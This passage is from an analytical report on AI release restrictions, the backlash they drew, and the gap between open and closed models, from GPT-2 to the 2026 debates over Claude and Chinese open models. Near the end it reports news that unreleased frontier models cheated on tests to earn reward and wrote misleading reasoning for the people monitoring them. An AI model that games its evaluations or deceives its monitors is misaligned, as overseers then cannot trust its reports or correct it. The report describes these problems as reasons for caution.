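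The same suspicion applies to Anthropic. Limits on chips and distillation would hold back its Chinese competitors, and a large company can afford safety tests more easily than a small one. But Amodei rejected the measure that would have helped Anthropic most directly, a ban on cheap Chinese models in the American market. He may have rejected it because supporting it would look bad. Still, his refusal is some evidence against the charge that Anthropic used safety as a cover for protectionism.

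Commercial motives do not make an argument wrong. Nvidia would want Hugging Face to have open models whether or not they helped in an emergency, and they did help. But because of those motives, signatures from 270 companies that save money on AI are weak evidence that open weights are safe, and much better evidence that a ban would be expensive.

### What Washington had decided by December 2026

A White House framework from early August lets companies voluntarily submit closed models to the government before release and explicitly does not restrict open models once developers have released them, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The administration had still not published the framework in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the arrangement a de facto licensing system and noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

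The framework came less than two weeks after the letter, but the letter may not have changed it much. The administration had favoured open weights since July 2025, officials had blocked similar restrictions that year, and a voluntary system could not have bound Moonshot. The letter more likely made a separate ban on Chinese models politically harder, by showing that nearly the whole industry would oppose one.

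No such ban had followed by early December. Congress and the administration worked on narrower measures instead.

| Measure | Position |
|---|---|
| Ban on American companies using Chinese open models | None |
| Entity List action over distillation | None by mid-October |
| China FIREWALL Act, which would bar federal agencies from using Chinese models or software built on them | Two House members introduced it on 1 October |
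| Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill, which would bar the Pentagon from using listed Chinese models and their derivatives | Not law by mid-October |
| Commerce Department rule against Chinese companies using advanced American chips remotely | Issued on 16 November |

The two bills would also affect private companies. Under the FIREWALL Act, a software firm that built a product on Kimi K3 could not sell that product to the government, and Zhou expects some contractors to avoid Chinese models altogether. The Senate bill also covers models made by retraining, compressing or merging a Chinese one, so giving such a model a new name would not exempt it.

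The chip rule described in Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) is closer to what Amodei had asked for. It limits the computing power available to train future Chinese models but does not restrict weights that are already public. Anthropic also acted against distillation in October, announcing technical changes and account bans that, by its own figures, cut the amount of Claude's reasoning that others could extract by 90 to 99 percent. Sacks suggested that such defences reduced the need for the government to intervene.

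China's draft export controls of 16 October cover 23 AI technologies but exempt anything already public through open-source releases or research papers, so they would not force the withdrawal of Kimi K3 either.

Pressure for further restrictions continued. In their report of 20 November, the House committees found that American businesses already used Chinese open models widely, often without keeping track, and that the United States had no open alternative as good for the price. Their first recommendation was to build one. They also called for better records of which models organisations were running and for penalties on illicit copying. On 2 December, the Business Software Alliance was still lobbying Congress to leave open weights available (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

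## How the cases compare

The table below compares the main restrictions. Net delay is how long the public waited because of a restriction, and the reactance effect is how much people's reactions shortened the wait. The figures for GPT-3 and DALL·E 2 assume that OpenAI would otherwise have published the weights, so they are upper limits. In the last column, "strong" means that people acted soon after the restriction and gave it as their reason. The grade doesn't measure how much they achieved.

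| Restriction | Set by | First comparable open or unrestricted access | Net delay | Likely reactance effect | Political result or change of policy | Evidence that the restriction caused the reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, staged release, 2019 | OpenAI | OpenGPT-2, August 2019 | 189 days | 24 to 75 days | None | Strong |
| GPT-3, private weights, 2020 | OpenAI | LLaMA leak, March 2023 | About 33 months | Close to zero | None | Strong for EleutherAI, moderate for Meta and BigScience |
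| GPT-3, a smaller version | OpenAI | GPT-J, June 2021 | About 12 months | Up to 8 months | None | Strong |
| DALL·E 2, private weights, 2022 | OpenAI | Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | 138 days | No estimate | A call in Congress for limits on Stable Diffusion | Weak, but strong for the first DALL·E |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0, image filter, 2022 | Stability AI | Users already had version 1.5 | None | No estimate | Company loosened the filter after 13 days | Strong |
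| LLaMA, approved researchers only, 2023 | Meta | Leak, March 2023 | 7 days | About 137 days | Two senators criticised Meta for lax control | Weak |
| LLaMA, ban on commercial use, 2023 | Meta | OpenLLaMA, June 2023 | At most 115 days | At least 29 days | Meta allowed commercial use in July | Strong |
| Claude, ban on Chinese-owned companies, 2025 | Anthropic | No estimate | No estimate | No estimate | None | Weak |
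| Claude, limits on military use, 2026 | Anthropic | No estimate | No estimate | No estimate | Federal retaliation; courts split | Strong, though judges dispute the motive |
| Claude Mythos Preview, partners only, 2026 | Anthropic | Fable 5, June 2026 (served, with safeguards) | 63 days | None found | None | Weak |
| Claude Fable 5, hidden limit on AI research, 2026 | Anthropic | No estimate | No estimate | No estimate | Company made the limit visible in about a day | Strong |
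| Claude Fable 5, export order, 2026 | US Commerce Department | Fable 5 again, July 2026 | 19 days | None found | Department lifted the order | Strong |
| SB 1047, 2024 | California legislature | Never in force | None | No estimate | Veto, then a narrower law | Strong |
| Ban on Chinese open models, 2026 | US officials (proposal only) | Never in force | None | No estimate | No ban by early December | Strong |

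Where an estimate is possible, the reaction usually removed less than half of the delay. The share was 11 to 28 percent for GPT-2, up to 40 percent for the smaller version of GPT-3 and at least 20 percent for LLaMA's licence. The LLaMA leak removed 95 percent, but there is little evidence that anger caused the leak. The angriest users, who objected to Stable Diffusion's filter and Fable 5's hidden limit, changed company policy within days but did not make open weights available any sooner. The amount of protest is therefore a poor guide to how much of a restriction's delay is lost.

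### Models that drew little reaction

The table is biased because it includes only restrictions that somebody objected to. A fairer sample is GPT-3 and the nine similar models that Cottier counted as coming before Meta's OPT-175B. The public could not freely download any of the ten, but GPT-3 is the only one that a volunteer group is known to have formed to copy.

DeepMind's Gopher was one of the other nine. Outsiders could not protest during the year before DeepMind announced it, but even afterwards nobody set up a project to rebuild it.

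Google showed its chatbot model LaMDA in May 2021 but did not release it to the public. LaMDA became famous in June 2022, when a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, said he believed it was sentient, but no large effort to copy it followed. There was, however, a reaction inside Google that a count of protests and replications would not include. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had helped create LaMDA, left in 2021, reportedly frustrated that the company would not release a chatbot. They founded Character.AI, which opened its own chatbot to the public in 2022.

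In March 2024 OpenAI announced Voice Engine, which imitates a person's voice from a 15-second recording. It gave access only to a small group of partners and warned of the risks of imitation in an election year. OpenAI had taken much the same approach with GPT-2, but this time few people objected, most likely because they could already buy voice cloning from companies such as ElevenLabs.

Researchers as a whole were also less hostile to withholding models than the response to GPT-2 suggested. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 machine-learning researchers in September and October 2019, after two students had published their copy of GPT-2 but before OpenAI's final release. Fifty-nine percent supported reviewing potentially harmful work before publication. While 84 percent thought researchers must always share a general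 description of their methods, only 22 percent thought they must always share the trained model.

Only 17 percent of the researchers invited took part, and those who did may have cared more than most about these questions. Respondents could also support a review without wanting a company to decide alone. They put the most trust in scientific associations and intergovernmental research organisations, neither of which had any say over GPT-2. Still, the people who rebuilt models or complained online were probably not typical of their field.

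### Does publicity about danger matter more than the restriction?

Publicity about danger was neither necessary nor sufficient to provoke a strong reaction. Voice Engine had such publicity but drew no strong reaction, while GPT-3 launched quietly and still led to the longest replication effort of any case. Restriction alone was not sufficient either, since Gopher was restricted without provoking a strong reaction.

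Replications got furthest when people had seen an ability they wanted, they had no good substitute, and someone was willing to pay for the computing. GPT-2 met all three conditions once Google offered free chips. Voice Engine already had good substitutes. For LaMDA, probably no one was willing to pay for the computing, and by 2022 people who wanted a large language model could already use GPT-3.

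Publicity about what a model can do seems to matter more than publicity about its danger. For a model like Mythos Preview, the two are almost impossible to separate, because a warning that it can break into computers also advertises it to anyone who wants that ability. OpenAI's warnings about GPT-2 had a similar effect, since many people would otherwise have seen it as a modest improvement on earlier models.

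### The usual gap between open and closed models

If open models match closed ones within a few months anyway, the quick appearance of an open equivalent to a restricted model is not evidence of backlash. In late 2024, TIME reported Epoch AI's finding, from a study led by Cottier, that open models were about a year behind. In October 2025, Epoch AI used an index that combines many tests and put the average lag since January 2023 at three months. For January to May 2026, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months.

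The two studies cover some of the same period, so the drop from a year to three months partly reflects a change of method. The newer method takes the best open model on each day and finds the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculates them many times from random samples of the test results. An open model counts as having caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5 percent of these recalculations. This test favors open models, and when Epoch AI instead required the open model's best-estimate score to be higher than the closed model's, the 2026 gap grew from four months to six.

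Developers can also tune a model to do well on public tests. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 tests and found that open models were four to six months behind on the public ones but eight to ten months behind on those with private questions. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a similar result from September 2026, when open models were about seven months behind on a new test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs.

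The most recent figures come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). For each open model, Raschka looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score on an index designed for comparisons over time. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, though the model had not got any worse. The gap grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open model, so a figure from a release day makes open models look closer to closed ones than they usually are.

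Raschka's measure also differs from how long it takes for a substitute for one particular model to appear. By his count, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind when it came out in July 2024, but TIME reported that open models took about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4. Both can be true, because a new open model can jump well past GPT-4 after a long period in which none had reached it. The 16 months is the relevant figure for someone waiting for an equivalent of GPT-4.

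| Closed model | First open model known to match it | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | LLaMA, leaked in March 2023 | About 33 months |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | About 16 months |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | At most 5 months |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | 2 months |

These four comparisons rely on different tests, but the wait for a matching open model has clearly become much shorter, both for models that provoked protests and for those that did not. There is no sign that developers copy a model faster because someone has restricted it. Fable 5 was at the centre of two disputes and Fable 5.1 features in none of the cases here, yet an open model matched Fable 5.1 sooner than Fable 5. Open models lag further behind in hacking, the ability for which Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview. Barry's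 October estimate puts that lag at six to seven months.

This comparison cannot fully rule out a reactance effect. If earlier protests sped up open development in general, they shortened the wait for restricted and ordinary models alike, so comparing the two would not reveal the effect.

### Falling costs, commercial rivalry and national policy

In the early cases, the wait for an equivalent model corresponds closely to training cost. The open equivalents of GPT-2 and DALL·E 2 were cheap to train and arrived within about six months, while the public waited nearly three years for an equivalent of the much more expensive GPT-3.

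The pattern does not hold after that. The best models of 2026 cost far more to train than GPT-3 did, but open equivalents arrived within months. The companies that made those equivalents also had less computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai combined. These developers must be making up the difference in other ways, such as training more efficiently or learning from closed models' answers.

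Falling costs matter more later on. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that a model small enough to run on a home graphics chip could match the best AI from a year or less earlier. This limits the gross delay, since even a restriction that nobody resents loses most of its effect once many people can afford to build an equivalent.

Commercial rivalry better explains recent open models. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Augusto Marietti, chief executive of the software company Kong, said in July that use of open models had surged over the past quarter because the leading closed ones were "too expensive". Raffi Krikorian, technology chief of the browser maker Mozilla, said that cheaper models could cost up to 50 times less and were good enough for many routine tasks. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the best open model three points behind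 the closed leader in September, at 60 percent of the price.

That quarter also included the restriction of Mythos Preview and the shutdown of Fable 5, so the timing alone would fit a backlash. Mozilla campaigns for open software, so it has an interest in the result. But both men named price as the reason, and usage figures from June had shown no rush away from Anthropic after the shutdown.

National policy helps explain which companies publish. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, gives a timeline of the most important open models.

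| Year | Important open models | Number from Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 | 0 |
| 2024 | 4 | 2 |
| 2025 | 6 | 5 |
| 2026, to August | 4 | 4 |

Chinese companies were therefore publishing strong models well before Anthropic banned Chinese-owned customers in September 2025 or withheld Mythos Preview. Those restrictions cannot have started the trend, though they may have made the Chinese models easier to promote. American policy has achieved less so far. The US government has encouraged open weights since July 2025, but the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was still 177 days behind on 3 December by Raschka's count, nearly twice as far behind as the best Chinese one.

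Even insiders have found it hard to judge how fast China is progressing. According to Axios, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in May that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 ten weeks later. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* estimated that the model had cut the gap in general ability from a debated six to nine months to perhaps three to five. Barry's later estimate for hacking, however, is at the low end of Amodei's range.

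### Cottier's forecast, four years later

When Cottier finished his study in late 2022, he forecast that what he called reactive openness would last for at least five years. He meant the kind of publishing that EleutherAI, Meta and BigScience had done in response to closed models. The forecast rested on two conditions:

- At least one developer would want to spread AI and would stay within a year of the best models. He was 70 percent confident of this.
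- People with less money would still resent their lack of access, enough for such a developer to help them. He was 80 percent confident of this.

If the two are independent, the chance that both hold is 0.7 × 0.8, or 56 percent, so the forecast was less confident than it sounds.

The five years end in late 2027, so it is too early for a final verdict. The first condition holds comfortably in 2026, since models from Moonshot and Z.ai are less than a year behind the best public models. It was in doubt earlier, when the public waited about 16 months for an open model to match GPT-4.

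The second is only partly right. Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as an answer to Anthropic's restricted access, which is the sort of reaction Cottier had in mind. But most recent open models come from companies that want customers, and most of their users seem to want a lower price. Openness has lasted, as he expected, but much of it is no longer a reaction to anyone's refusal.

Cottier was also 70 percent confident that the three leading developers would become more closed each year. That is true of their best models. The strongest models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were available only as services in Epoch AI's data from May 2026. But OpenAI published a weaker model, gpt-oss, in August 2025, and Google has published several small ones. The public can download these models without the developer giving away its lead.

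He thought it more likely than not that reactive openness would shrink substantially after five years, either because the leaders would get too far ahead for anyone to copy or because the developers who kept up would decide that publishing was too dangerous. Z.ai's two weeks of safety checks in August are a small step towards the second of these. Whether the first is happening depends on how good the leading companies' unreleased models are.

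### What went with a stronger reaction

Any pattern is tentative because there are so few cases and several of these features often occur together. Low rebuilding cost has the clearest link to successful replication, at least up to 2023, as the contrast between GPT-2 and GPT-3 shows.

Unequal access appears in nearly every case. Researchers resented journalists' early look at GPT-2, and Z.ai complained about Anthropic's choice of partners for Mythos Preview. But OpenAI gave Voice Engine to selected partners too, and hardly anyone objected. Unequal access gives people a grievance, but to mobilize they also need to want the model and have a way to act.

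Fable 5's hidden limit led to the fastest retreat, though that is a single case. Concealment can also prevent a reaction for as long as it works, as it did for Gopher. A developer therefore risks much more by hiding a limit in a product that thousands of experts are testing than by keeping quiet about a model no outsider has seen.

Reactance theory predicts that people will resist losing something they already have, and the response to sudden withdrawals was quick. The protests over Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the order against Fable 5 both came within two weeks, while the first open copy of GPT-2 took six months. But signing a letter is much quicker than training a model, so the difference in speed is weak evidence of how strongly people felt.

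Government involvement changed the kind of reaction more than its strength. When a company withholds a model, others can rebuild it, but a law that covers every model of its kind would cover the rebuilt one too. Opponents of government limits therefore turned to lobbying, open letters and the courts. These methods favour organised companies with money, whereas a few students or volunteers could rebuild a model that OpenAI withheld. The Pentagon dispute is the exception, because the government was the customer objecting to the restrictions.

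### Effects that build up over time

Calculating the delay separately for each case leaves out how one reaction helps the next. EleutherAI did not shorten the wait for a full equivalent of GPT-3, but it helped later projects. Meta trained OPT-175B partly on data from the Pile, EleutherAI's text collection, and some people from EleutherAI helped with BLOOM and OpenLLaMA. Cottier calls this kind of process a diffusion cascade, in which published data, software and smaller models make it easier to build the next large model. The reaction to OpenAI's decision in 2020 probably shortened the delay more in later cases than it did for GPT-3 itself.

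Political organisations can last in the same way. The campaign against SB 1047 ended with the veto, but some of its backers then helped launch Leading the Future, so a legislator who proposes a similar law now faces a super PAC that did not exist in 2024.

Release restrictions have also become more common. Few developers had tried anything like GPT-2's staged release before 2019, but by 2026 OpenAI and Z.ai were both running early-access programs for cyber defenders. The open copies of GPT-2 did not stop other developers from adopting the idea of staged release.

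It is harder to tell whether repeated warnings have made people distrust safety claims. The harm that OpenAI feared from GPT-2 mostly did not occur, and sceptics of Mythos Preview suspected hype from the start. This is consistent with growing distrust, but none of the studies here asked the same people about it over several years. Some people also distrusted OpenAI's motives in 2019, before there was any record of false alarms.

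### The debate over keeping models internal

The next restriction could go further than any in the table. In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models had been difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates told her that many employees no longer believed the companies could release the models safely.

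The sources described two technical problems. First, developers train models partly by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models are better at cheating to earn the reward. Second, researchers used to check a model's behaviour by reading its written reasoning, but the most advanced models now show less of it or write a misleading version for the people monitoring them.

Employees were debating whether to stop offering future frontier models to the public and use them only inside the company. Some thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. Two dozen sources is a lot for a story of this kind, but that number doesn't show what share of employees agree.

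Neither company had announced an internal-only policy by early December. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. It had already delayed the start of training for one recent model to improve security.

An internal-only model would be harder to copy than a released one. Rivals could not train on its answers, and no early users would demonstrate its abilities, as they did with GPT-3. But companies would still advertise those abilities whenever they published results. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so competitors already know that such a model is possible. Someone could also steal the weights, or employees could leave and build something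 similar, as LaMDA's creators did.

The delay would also become harder to measure. Raschka notes that companies may have used private models to reach the scores he lists sooner than the public record shows, and Epoch AI says its figures may understate the gap partly because some models are unreleased. If the leading companies stopped releasing their best models, the highest public scores would stop rising. Open models would then seem to be catching up even if the real gap were growing.

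The first public responses have been small. Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Employees Fear Models Are Too Unsafe to Ever Release* (2026) repeated the story and drew a very short discussion, in which one reader wondered whether "recycling this same line" with every major release still worked. People had the same suspicion about GPT-2.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised a more serious objection. Amodei had proposed making companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a newly trained model to help develop a more capable one. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) wants to also require companies to offer the model to the public for at least 90 days before using it this way. He argues that developers would learn more about making AI safe if the rule applied to the whole industry.

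Patel's proposal also addresses Jeremy Howard's complaint about Fable 5, that Anthropic would keep using its best model for research while hindering everyone else. Under the proposal, a company could still withhold a model it considered dangerous but could not use that model to build the next one.
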